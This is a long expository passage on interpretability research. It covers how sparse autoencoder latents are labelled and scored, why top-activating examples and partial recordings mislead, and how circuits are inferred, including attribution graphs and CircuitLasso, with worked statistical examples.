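Language models now do most of this reading. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded latents' activations on 10 million tokens from RedPajama. For each latent, a second language model, the explainer, read 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked and wrote a short label. In a test called detection, a scorer model then used the label to try to pick out the passages that activated the latent from a mixed set. In an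 older test, simulation, the scorer predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200.

The labelling text is a second sample, separate from the text that trained the SAE, and it limits which latents can get a label. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of latents never activated on the 10 million tokens. On text from the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never activated.

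### Why the strongest examples mislead

A researcher who reads only the passages that most activate a feature has selected her sample by the feature's activation, which is what she wants to explain. If she always reads the top ten, collecting more text makes the selection more extreme. The top ten of 10,000 activations are the top 0.1%, and the top ten of a million are the top 0.001%.

Suppose that a latent activates 10,000 times in a collection of text, and that the label "song titles" fits its activations as follows.

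| Activations, strongest first | Number | Share the label fits | Number it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Next 900 | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Remaining 9,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 900 |
| All | 10,000 | 15% | 1,535 |

If the researcher reads ten passages from the top 100, the label has a 60% chance of fitting all of them (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), even though it is wrong for about 85% of the latent's activations.

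Weak activations may matter less than strong ones, so activations could be weighted by strength. If the average strength is 10 in the top group, 5 in the next and 1 in the rest, the label accounts for 4,550 of a total activation of 14,500, or 31%. This is twice the share when activations count equally, but still a minority. Whether to weight by strength depends on the claim. A researcher who uses the latent as an alarm, and ignores it below a high threshold, only needs the label to hold above that threshold. If she ablates the latent throughout the text, she changes the model's computation at all 10,000 tokens, including those where the latent activates weakly.

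Scoring a label can repeat the sampling bias in the examples used to write it. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests each label on up to 64 active passages, all from the upper half of the latent's activations. The label in the example fits 21% of the upper half, so it would score somewhat too high on this test and far too high on a test of the top 100. Paulo and colleagues note that simulation tests usually include extra passages from the top, which biases the score but reduces its variance with little computation.

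### The illusion in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about naming a feature from its top examples. BERT is a Google language model that turns a sentence into vectors. The team ran it on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering data set, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they kept the final-layer vector at the marker token that opens the input, and treated each of its 768 entries as a neuron.

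In the Quora data, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each set of sentences on its own would have supported a confident label.

To find out how common this was, the team had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. A pattern could be any shared property of content, wording or structure. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the team had chosen them. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, 27 of the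 33 for random directions, and 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences.

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, whereas a neuron with one consistent meaning would have only one. This average is the closest the paper comes to reporting how often a label from one collection failed on another. The top sentences for random directions, which have no special role in the network, shared a pattern as often as those for neurons did. Finding a pattern in a neuron's ten top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron encodes it.

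Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to differences between the collections. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence's vector came from, so each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and following a direction to its end leads to different sentences in each. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to fall in a cluster of related sentences, even if the direction means nothing elsewhere. Consistent with this, top sentences with a pattern were more similar to their near neighbours than top sentences without one were to theirs. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

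Some directions kept a meaning across collections. Within any one collection, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs.

The paper recommends testing interpretations on several data sets, which requires a separate list of the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in each one. When the team compared the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations in two data sets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, if the two data sets were merged, the ten strongest sentences would all come from one of them.

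### Whether sparse autoencoders remove the illusion

Top examples can also mislead when naming SAE latents, even though latents seem more interpretable than the neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest activations were concise and described those examples accurately but often missed the rest of the distribution. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) add in *Circuit Insights* that when a latent has one dominant meaning and some lesser ones, labels based on top examples almost always describe only the dominant one.

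van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far label scores depend on the text. They took about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored them on the Pile, a web collection called C4, Wikipedia and computer code. They then calculated what share of the variance in scores came from stable differences between latents. A share of 1 would mean that every latent kept its score when the text changed. For detection, it was 0.15 on Pythia and 0.41 on Apertus; for simulation, it was 0.03 and 0.16. Redrawing the examples from a single collection was no better, with shares of 0.18 and 0.07 for detection and about zero for simulation.

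The differences between collections did not show up in the averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections, but almost none of the ten latents that scored best on the Pile were among the ten that scored best on C4. The differences did not reliably show up in the wording of the labels either, because labels from different conditions remained similar even when their scores diverged.

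A latent for programming terms may rightly score low on Wikipedia, so some of the variation between collections is legitimate. That explanation is much weaker for the Pile and C4, which are both general text. Sampling variance probably causes much of the instability. Van der Ben and colleagues used only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each collection, and requiring ten active examples per latent would have halved the number of Apertus latents they could test. More text might therefore make the scores steadier. The experiment did not examine the bias towards strong activations.

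### Precision and recall

A latent can fail to match its label in two ways, which become clear if one treats the latent as a detector of whatever the label names. Its precision is the share of its activations that fit the label, which is 15% in the example above. Its recall is the share of passages fitting the label on which it activates. (Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the latent's activity, which swaps the two terms.)

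Even a complete list of a latent's activations is not enough to estimate its recall. In the example, 1,535 activations fit the label "song titles". Recall is 77% if the collection contains 2,000 passages with song titles, but 3% if it contains 50,000. The list of active passages is the same in both cases. To estimate recall, the researcher has to find passages that fit the label and check how often the latent activates on them.

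Most scoring tests include silent passages, but not in the proportion found in ordinary text. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 10,000, and its label matches 90% of the active passages and 1% of the silent ones. In a test with 100 of each, the label matches 90 active passages and one silent one, so the latent's recall, the share of matching passages on which it is active, appears to be 99%. In a million passages of ordinary text, the label matches 90 active passages and 9,999 silent ones, so the true recall is 0.9%. The researcher could reweight the test to the natural proportions, but her estimate would then depend on the single silent passage that happened to match.

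In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this difficulty by generating the passages. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent was active, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. They never wrote a label, so a bad label could not cause a low score. In an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

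The generated passages might have failed because they didn't match the pattern in the real examples. To check, people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of additional real examples.

Poor recall thus affected about 6% of the apparently interpretable latents. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test covered only latents that activated at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still responded to short extracts, which excluded 79% of latents in SAEs of this size. Ten of the 15 model passages also came from the top of the distribution, so the test mostly measures recall for the concept that the strongest examples suggest. Average recall was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94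 with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. One known cause is the sparsity penalty, which can keep a general latent from activating when a more specific one is active, as in the earlier example of "dog" and "labrador".

A label that is too broad also produces low recall. In one example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their labels, described a latent as responding to web development instructions. Texts that fitted this description did not activate the latent at all, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another latent, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were chosen to show the advantage of the paper's own labelling method, so they do not indicate how common such errors are.

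### Better samples and harder tests

The obvious way to avoid relying on top examples is to show the explainer passages from the whole range of activations. When Paulo and colleagues sampled at random from a broader set, the labels covered more of a latent's behaviour but sometimes described its strongest examples less well. Sampling from each tenth of the distribution could produce labels too broad to be informative. The sampling is not always at fault, because a latent's weaker activations may have nothing in common. In that case no short label will fit them, and a vague label with a low score represents the latent better than a specific one.

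*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes up to ten top passages with five from each quarter of the distribution. For the latent in the example, "song titles" would fit about 13 of these 30 passages. The explainer would see the strongest pattern and that most of the other passages don't fit it. The mixture still can't be used to estimate precision, because it would give 43% when the true figure is 15%.

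Sampling the whole range takes more storage, because a researcher who wants only the top passages can discard the rest as she goes. Golimblevskaia and colleagues needed about 12 GB per layer to store the activations from 24 million tokens. At the same rate, storing the activations from the 2.3 billion tokens in their larger collection would take more than a terabyte per layer.

Testing a label on several data sets multiplies the compute needed to run the model. If the label fits on web text but fails on code, either the label is wrong or the latent does something different in code. Reading the code passages that activate the latent may show which, but a summary score will not. Repeating the test on several random draws from one collection takes less compute, and van der Ben and colleagues recommend it as a minimum check before comparing scores.

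A label is harder to test when the passages that don't activate the latent are near misses. If the latent activates on song titles, a passage about film titles is harder to rule out than a random one about gardening. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds near misses by looking where a latent with a similar decoder direction is active. It also takes its test passages from different articles than the passages it showed the explainer. Near misses reveal labels that are slightly too broad, but because the researcher selected them for difficulty, the score does not estimate how often the label fails on ordinary text.

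Generated passages can test labels for rare concepts that a text collection hardly contains, but testing labels this way costs more than writing them. *FADE* (2025), a framework for testing labels with both generated and natural text, puts the cost at $36 per thousand features for Llama-3.1-8B, excluding computing time. At the rate Paulo and colleagues quote, writing a thousand labels costs 20 cents. The two figures involve different models and prices, but the gap helps explain why public collections contain many labels that nobody has tested this way.

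### Labels from weights and circuits

If top examples are a biased sample of text, a researcher could try to name latents without any text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The direct contribution of an earlier latent *j* to a later latent *i* on an input x is

a_j(x) · (d_j · e_i)

where a_j(x) is the activation of *j*, d_j is its decoder direction and e_i is the encoder direction of *i*. Only the first factor depends on the input. The second is a fixed number that anyone can calculate from the weights.

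WeightLens multiplies a latent's encoder direction by the vector for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens with unusually high results. It then adds the tokens that describe any earlier latent with an unusually large d_j · e_i. Many of these connections are accidental, so the researcher runs the model on each candidate token alone and uses the tokens that activate the latent as its label.

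This method labeled 58.8% of latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the rest depend on context, so no single token activates them. Labels from activations also scored poorly on these latents, so the method works best where existing methods already do reasonably well.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues print scores for ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. In all ten, the weight-based labels beat two sets of activation-based labels on FADE's clarity score but did worse on its purity score. Clarity is high when texts written from the label activate the latent strongly. Purity, which resembles precision, is high when the latent's strong activations fit the label. One latent shows why a label can score well on clarity but badly on purity. Its weight-based label was "receptor", a word that does activate it, but the latent also fires on Python code for drawing plots. The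 method rejected words like "plots" because they did not activate the latent in isolation.

CircuitLens is designed for latents that depend on context. It uses text but also examines what caused each activation. For each passage, it identifies the earlier tokens that contributed most through the attention heads and hides the others. It then groups passages that share the same contributing heads and latents, has an explainer label each group, and merges the labels. The merged label can therefore include all the meanings of a latent that has several.

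CircuitLens labels from the top activations in 2.3 billion tokens scored higher on clarity and purity, in every layer, than CircuitLens labels from the full range of activations in 24 million tokens. This comparison cannot separate the effect of using top activations from the effect of using almost a hundred times as much text. The clarity score may also favour top examples, because texts generated from a label that names only the strongest trigger will activate the latent strongly.

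Combining both methods on the small collection reduced the dependence on data. The combined labels had higher clarity than activation-based labels from the large collection in eight of ten layers, but lower purity in nine. The circuit analysis takes about 8 GPU-hours per thousand latents, or roughly 130 GPU-hours for one layer's transcoder with 16,000 latents. Both methods still depend partly on the choice of text, because the transcoder itself learned its latents from a particular collection.

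### Answerability across domains

Some researchers instead start with a concept and search for a latent that represents it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched a Gemma 2 SAE with 131,000 latents for ones that indicate whether a question is answerable. They looked for the latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in a set of 2,000 from SQuAD, a data set of passages with questions, some of which the passage does not answer. As a baseline, they trained linear probes, which are classifiers that use the whole activation vector.

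They then tested the latents on four other kinds of question. The first two came from IDK, which resembles SQuAD, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. Both data sets also pair passages with questions. The third kind of question asked for the result of an equation in which a variable might be undefined, and the fourth asked for the age of either a well-known actor or a person with an invented name.

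The best latents were right about 80% of the time on new SQuAD questions, and the probes about 90%. The conference abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* describes the latents' transfer to other datasets as ranging from almost random to better than the probes. In layer 31, several latents did well on the equations, and a few matched the probe on IDK and did considerably better than chance on the celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. The probes' accuracy on new kinds of question also changed considerably with the random choice of training examples.

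Heindrich and colleagues reworded the SQuAD prompt in five ways, which had little effect on the latents or the probe. A researcher who tested a latent only on reworded prompts would have concluded that it was robust. Combinations of up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other data sets they did no better than the best single latent.

When the team searched each data set separately, they found latents with more than 80% accuracy on each. In layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were not the ones the SQuAD search had selected, so searching one data set had missed useful latents in the dictionary. Starting from BoolQ instead gave considerably worse results, perhaps because it has only one kind of unanswerable question, made by pairing a passage with a question about a similar passage.

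These results don't show whether Gemma 2 has a general feature for answerability. The SAE may have split one feature into several latents, as Heindrich and colleagues suggest. Or recognising an actor's name and noticing an undefined variable may be separate computations that have only the researcher's label in common. Either way, "answerability" is too broad a name for a latent found using only SQuAD.

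## Tracing a circuit when components are missing from the graph

Once latents have names, a researcher can try to work out which of them affect which. An edge from A to B in a circuit diagram means that changing A would change B. The simplest evidence for an edge is that B tends to be high when A is high, but this also happens when a third component affects both. If her data leave out the third component, she may draw an edge from A to B even though A does not affect B.

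### A hidden common cause

Suppose that a component C has a variance of 1 over some set of prompts, and that two later components read from it:

A = C + noise of variance 1

B = 2C + noise of variance 1

The noise terms are independent of C and of each other, and A has no effect on B. A researcher who records only A and B fits a line that predicts B from A. Its slope is

Cov(A, B) / Var(A) = 2 / 2 = 1

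so B seems to rise by 1 whenever A rises by 1. The covariance is 2 because C enters A once and B twice. The standard error of the slope is about 0.12 with 100 prompts and 0.012 with 10,000, so collecting more prompts only makes her more confident in an edge that isn't there.

Recording C solves the problem. If she predicts B from A and C together, A gets a coefficient of 0 and C gets 2, because once C is known, the only variation left in A is its own noise. Intervening on A also works. If she sets A to values of her own choosing, A no longer carries any information about C, and B does not change.

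A hidden component can also lie between A and B. Suppose that A again has a variance of 2, that M = A + noise of variance 1, and that B = M + noise of variance 2. Raising A raises M, which raises B, so A does affect B, but indirectly. The slope is again 1, as it would be if A acted on B directly, with B = A + noise of variance 3. When the noise is Gaussian, all three networks produce the same joint distribution of A and B, so no number of recordings of A and B alone can distinguish them. This problem is called non-identifiability.

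| True structure | Slope of B on A | Slope once the hidden component is recorded | Change in B when A is raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C feeds both A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M lies between A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A acts on B directly | 1 | (nothing hidden) | 1 |

Recording the hidden component brings the slope to zero whether that component is C or M, so a slope of zero does not show that A is irrelevant to B. To tell these cases apart, the researcher also needs to know whether the component is computed before A, as C is, or after it, as M is.

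A missing component can hide a real edge as well as create a false one. If B = 2C − A + noise, the covariance of A and B is 2 − 2 = 0, so the slope is zero even though raising A by 1 lowers B by 1.

### What neuroscientists learned from partial recordings

Neuroscientists call this the common input problem. They can usually record only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit, and they often have to infer the connections from activity alone.

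Huang (2015), in *Effects of hidden nodes on network structure inference*, worked out small cases exactly, using model neurons that are always in one of two states. Two recorded neurons have no connection to each other, but each has a coupling of strength J to the same hidden neuron. If the hidden neuron has no bias towards either state, a standard inference method reports a coupling between the recorded neurons of

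tanh²J / (1 − tanh⁴J)

For J = 1 this is 0.87, although the true value is zero. Couplings in this model have no direction, so a single hidden neuron lying between the two would give the same number. With a chain of three hidden neurons between them, the inferred coupling falls to 0.38. It also falls if a strong bias holds the shared hidden neuron in one state, because a hidden component creates a false connection only to the extent that it varies. This suggests that interpretability researchers who suspect a particular common cause can guard against it by choosing prompts on which it stays constant.

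In simulations of 100 neurons, Huang found that the error in the inferred couplings grew with the number of hidden neurons.

Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2013), in *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem in neural connectivity*, tested a remedy on simulated data. Their network had 50 neurons, 16 of which had no connections to one another but received shared input from the others. When they recorded only those 16, for 5 million time steps, they inferred many connections among them that did not exist. They then recorded a random selection of neurons at each step, on average 16 of the 50. With the same amount of data, this produced a good estimate for the whole network, including the original 16.

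The method works because it only requires data on how each pair of neurons varies together. In the worked example, a researcher could record A with B, A with C, and B with C on separate occasions, without ever recording all three at once. The covariances are 2, 1 and 2 respectively, and the variances of A and C are 2 and 1. These five numbers give the correct coefficients of 0 for A and 2 for C. Scanning the network in fixed blocks would fail, because some pairs would never be recorded together.

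Soudry and colleagues found that recording only part of a network at a time requires a longer experiment. The recording time has to grow roughly in proportion to N/p², where N is the number of neurons and p is the fraction recorded at each step. Recording a tenth of the network at a time therefore takes about a hundred times as long as recording all of it.

The nematode *C. elegans* allows something similar with real recordings, because its wiring varies little between animals. In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) pooled 21 recordings that each captured a different subset of the worm's 302 neurons. They show that an inferred coupling equals the average true effect plus a bias that depends on how the hidden neurons correlate with the recorded ones. In their worked example, the true effect is 0 and the bias is 1. They expect the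 bias to be modest in the worm, where they could identify most of the neurons, provided that all the animals share the same dynamics.

Their analysis also covers omitted time steps. Suppose a neuron's next value is a₁ times its current value plus a₂ times its previous one. A researcher who examines only consecutive pairs of values will estimate a₁ + a₂b, where b measures how well the current value predicts the previous one. This estimate mixes the two effects. Leaving out layers of a transformer can mix effects in the same way, because the residual stream carries each component's output to every later layer.

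### A good fit with the wrong mechanism

Partial recording can also lead to the wrong account of how a whole circuit works. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) simulates two networks that each keep a running total of an input signal. One is a line attractor, in which a single pattern of activity sustains itself. The other is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern fades but passes the signal on to the next.

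They recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a small model to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both were line attractors. The usual score for a line attractor is log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the decay times of the two slowest patterns, and other researchers had treated any score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both fitted models scored above 6, so their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next, but the real chain had no such pattern.

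A small model cannot contain a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only through a self-sustaining pattern. Qian and colleagues also derived the result of fitting a model to a simple chain with unlimited recording time, as the hidden part of the chain becomes very long. The fitted model recovers every real connection between recorded neurons, but it adds a connection of strength 1 from the last recorded neuron to itself. That neuron changes slowly because hidden neurons upstream send it a slowly changing signal, but the model reproduces the slowness with the self-connection.

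Partial recording does not always mislead. When the true network was a line attractor, Qian and colleagues recovered it from 5% of its neurons. But a researcher who finds a line attractor does not know whether the true network is one or partial recording only made it look like one. Qian and colleagues recommend perturbing the circuit directly to find out.

Recording every neuron would not have been enough either, according to Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026). They simulated part of a zebrafish's visual system, with 36 units and known wiring. Visual input was a common cause of all the activity they recorded. When they withheld that input from the true circuit, the circuit predicted the units' activity worse than a baseline that used only the average of past activity.

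With the input restored, they had a language model write and refine candidate models. The most accurate one beat standard forecasting methods on familiar stimuli, but it failed on a new kind of stimulus and its connections were wrong. When they specified which connections existed, the search found a model with the correct signs and roughly the correct strengths.

Chen and Yang (2024), in *Maximum Caliber Infers Effective Coupling and Response from Spiking Networks*, propose a warning sign that requires no intervention. They estimate the effect of one neuron on another twice, once while a third neuron is silent and once while it is active. The estimates may differ in size, but if they have opposite signs, the connection is probably spurious. A false edge can still pass this check. In the worked example, both estimates would be positive if the third neuron were unrelated to C.

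### What is different about artificial networks

A researcher with a language model's weights has advantages that these neuroscientists lacked. She can record every head and neuron. She can run the same prompt again and get the same activations, so recording different components on different runs is as good as recording them together. She knows from the architecture which components can read from which. She can also set any activation to any value, which removes the influence of a common cause.

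In an artificial network, a component is usually missing from the graph because researchers chose to leave it out, as Wang and colleagues did with the MLP blocks.

The same difficulty arises when the nodes of the graph are latents. A researcher can record every neuron, but she can record a feature only if her dictionary has a latent for it. A latent that tracks the feature imperfectly only partly solves the problem. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for C, but 80% of its variance comes from C and the rest is noise. If the researcher predicts B from A and this latent, A's coefficient falls from 1 to 1/3. It stays above zero because A still carries some information about C that the latent lacks.

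### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed a method that uses the model's weights, rather than correlations, to draw edges between latents. The resulting attribution graph shows how a model arrived at a particular token on a particular prompt. They tested the method on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a companion paper by the same group applies it to Haiku at length.

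The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, whereas the transcoders described earlier each cover one MLP block. The largest versions had 10 million latents for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

The replacement model keeps the original attention heads but substitutes the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the agreement is probably higher on ordinary text. Errors also accumulate, because an inaccurate output in one layer gives the latents in later layers unfamiliar input.

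A model that agrees with the original half the time is a weak basis for explaining any one answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at each layer and position. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their values from the original run. The local model reproduces the original activations and logits exactly, but the corrections guarantee this agreement, so it does not show that the two models work in the same way.

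With those quantities frozen, the influence of one latent on another is linear. The edge from a source latent *s* to a target latent *t* has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of *s* on this prompt and w(s→t) measures how strongly what *s* writes reaches what *t* reads, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to its total input before its activation threshold applies.

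One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Latents for each word promote latents for writing its first letter in the right place, and these promote the token "DAG".

### Error nodes as visible hidden causes

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. These have edges leading out but none leading in, because the transcoder does not show what produced them. If a latent's total input is 5, with 3 from earlier latents, 0.5 from prompt tokens and 1.5 from error nodes, the graph leaves 30% of that input unexplained.

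If the dictionary has no latent for C, the part of C's output that the transcoder does not predict enters the graph through error nodes with edges to both A and B. This improves on a partial neural recording, which has nothing to show where a cause is missing. The graph also has no edge from A to B if A writes nothing that B reads, even if the two are closely correlated.

This protection is incomplete because the transcoder comes from a kind of regression. Training adjusts what each latent writes to predict the MLP outputs as well as possible on a body of text. If there is no latent for C, but the latent for A is usually active when C is, training can reduce the error by making A's latent write part of what the MLP computes from C. In the linear example, with A as the only predictor, training would give it a weight of 1 towards B. The edge calculation would then show a connection that exists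 in the transcoder but not in the original model.

Cross-layer latents can also hide intermediate steps. A latent in an early layer can write directly to the predicted MLP output of a much later one, so a single edge may stand for a computation that passes through several MLP blocks in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues regard the simpler graphs as a major advantage of the design. In the worked example, such an edge would omit M but represent a real effect.

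### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head determines which earlier positions to read from and copies information from them. Attribution graphs represent only the copying. If a latent influences the output by changing where a head attends, the graph has no edge for that influence.

In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns.

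The omission would be serious for the sentence about Mary and John, because the proposed circuit selects the name by steering the Name Movers' attention. An attribution graph could show "Mary" being copied to the end of the sentence, but not the steps that selected "Mary" over "John". A reader might conclude that the model simply copies a name from the sentence.

Researchers can separately study which positions an attention head attends to by analysing how the head compares its query with the key at each position. Ameisen and colleagues note that earlier work on attention-only models did this. This approach requires a further analysis for every important head.

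### Pruning and the choice of prompt

About a hundred latents are active at each token position, and the full graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that contribute least, directly or indirectly, to the chosen output. Their default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the amount of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so the researchers group related latents by hand into "supernodes" before drawing a diagram.

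Pruning does not create false edges, because the strength of every edge is calculated from the full graph. If pruning removes C, a common cause of A and B, no new edge appears between A and B. Pruning does lose the combined effect of many small contributions, and a reader of the final diagram cannot tell how much of an effect came from the removed nodes.

The graph also has no nodes for inactive latents. If one latent prevents another from activating, the second does not appear in the graph, even when its inactivity explains the model's answer. This makes it hard to find out why a model did not say something.

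Each graph describes one prompt. To describe connections that hold across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues used a fixed product of decoder and encoder directions, as WeightLens does, and called it a "virtual weight". Many of the largest weights made no sense. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so some pairs have large weights by accident. If the two latents in a pair are never active together, the connection has no effect.

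Their partial remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often the latents are active together:

V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target, and E is the average over a collection of text. Suppose one connection has V = 2 but its latents are never active together, and another has V = 0.01 but its source has an average activation of 50 when the target is active. The formula gives 0 for the first connection, despite its larger weight, and 0.5 for the second.

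More of the top connections made sense after this adjustment. But Ameisen and colleagues caution that many extremely small weights received high values, so the ranking depends heavily on which latents occur together. Both earlier problems therefore return. Different text would give different rankings, and a direct connection between two latents with a common cause will rank highly even if it is slight.

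Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary, reports that only about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight. If so, published graphs probably over-represent the prompts on which the method works and are not a fair sample of how well the model's behaviour can be explained. Outsiders can now investigate this themselves, since Anthropic has released the software and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

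### Intervening to check the graph

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing latents in the original model and comparing the effects with what the edges predicted. They usually set a group of latents to the negative of their original activations, which is a larger change than setting them to zero.

One test used the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completed with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph had one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing either the "sport" latents or the "Michael Jordan" latents had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller one on the other group, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

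Another test used Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. According to the graph, one path computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the output changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 would give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the output was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers, and describe the results overall as qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

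These checks are much better evidence than correlations, but they miss some of the same things the graph misses. The researchers held attention patterns fixed during the interventions too, so a latent that works by redirecting attention would still appear unimportant. For the acronym prompt, they chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the answer, which probably makes the effects look stronger than an average choice would.

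Changing a latent can also mislead when the latent has absorbed the effect of a missing cause. To change a latent, the researcher adds the corresponding change in its output to the model's own MLP outputs. This tests how later components respond to the added change, but not whether the MLP would have produced that change in response to what the latent reads. If the latent for A has learned to write part of what the MLP computes from C, changing the latent will affect everything downstream of that computation and seem to confirm the false edge. A stricter test would change what the latent reads and let the original MLP block respond.

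### Circuits learned without intervening on edges

Testing edges between latents one at a time takes a lot of compute, because two layers with 32,768 latents each have more than a billion possible edges between them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids testing each edge separately with a method called CircuitLasso. The method records activations on many prompts and predicts each later component from all the earlier ones, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The nonzero coefficients are the edges. Because CircuitLasso uses only recorded activations, it has the hidden-cause problem in its original form.

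Yin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Inferring causes from regression normally requires causal sufficiency, the assumption that no unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones. They say this assumption holds only approximately in a transformer, because of the residual stream and because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. They describe their result as a map of the strongest dependencies among the recorded components and warn against treating its coefficients as exact causal effects.

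They also argue that the penalty filters out weak dependencies, whether these come from missing components or from small real effects. The penalty doesn't help when a hidden cause is strong. In the worked example, the false slope is 1, and a direct effect of A on B can produce exactly the same data. Any penalty large enough to remove the false edge would therefore also remove a real edge that produced the same data.

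Using layer order to set the direction of each edge rules out edges that run backwards through the network. But component A can come before component B without affecting it, so a common cause could still explain the association between them.

On a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso did about as well as methods based on interventions. It averaged 3.16 missing or extra edges per task, compared with 2.98 for EAP-ig, the best established method, and took a third of the time. On the 16 synthetic tasks, it added an average of 0.44 false edges, slightly fewer than EAP-ig. But the true circuits in those tasks average only 3.3 edges, and CircuitLasso missed 1.9 of them, compared with 1.65 for EAP-ig.

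The low number of false edges is encouraging, but the benchmark does little to test the effect of hidden causes, because its nodes are the networks' own components, which the researchers can record in full. When the nodes are latents, some of the relevant features may be missing.

Yin and colleagues also applied the method to latents in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences from a data set about grammar. The result included an edge from a latent for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a latent for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They consider the edge spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

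The way they prepared the data makes such edges more likely. They averaged each latent over all the tokens in a sentence, so a latent active on "hungry" and another active on "himself" rise together because the same sentence activates both, even if neither affects the other. There were also almost four times as many candidate sources for each edge as there were sentences, so many different sets of edges could fit the data, and the penalty determined which one was selected.

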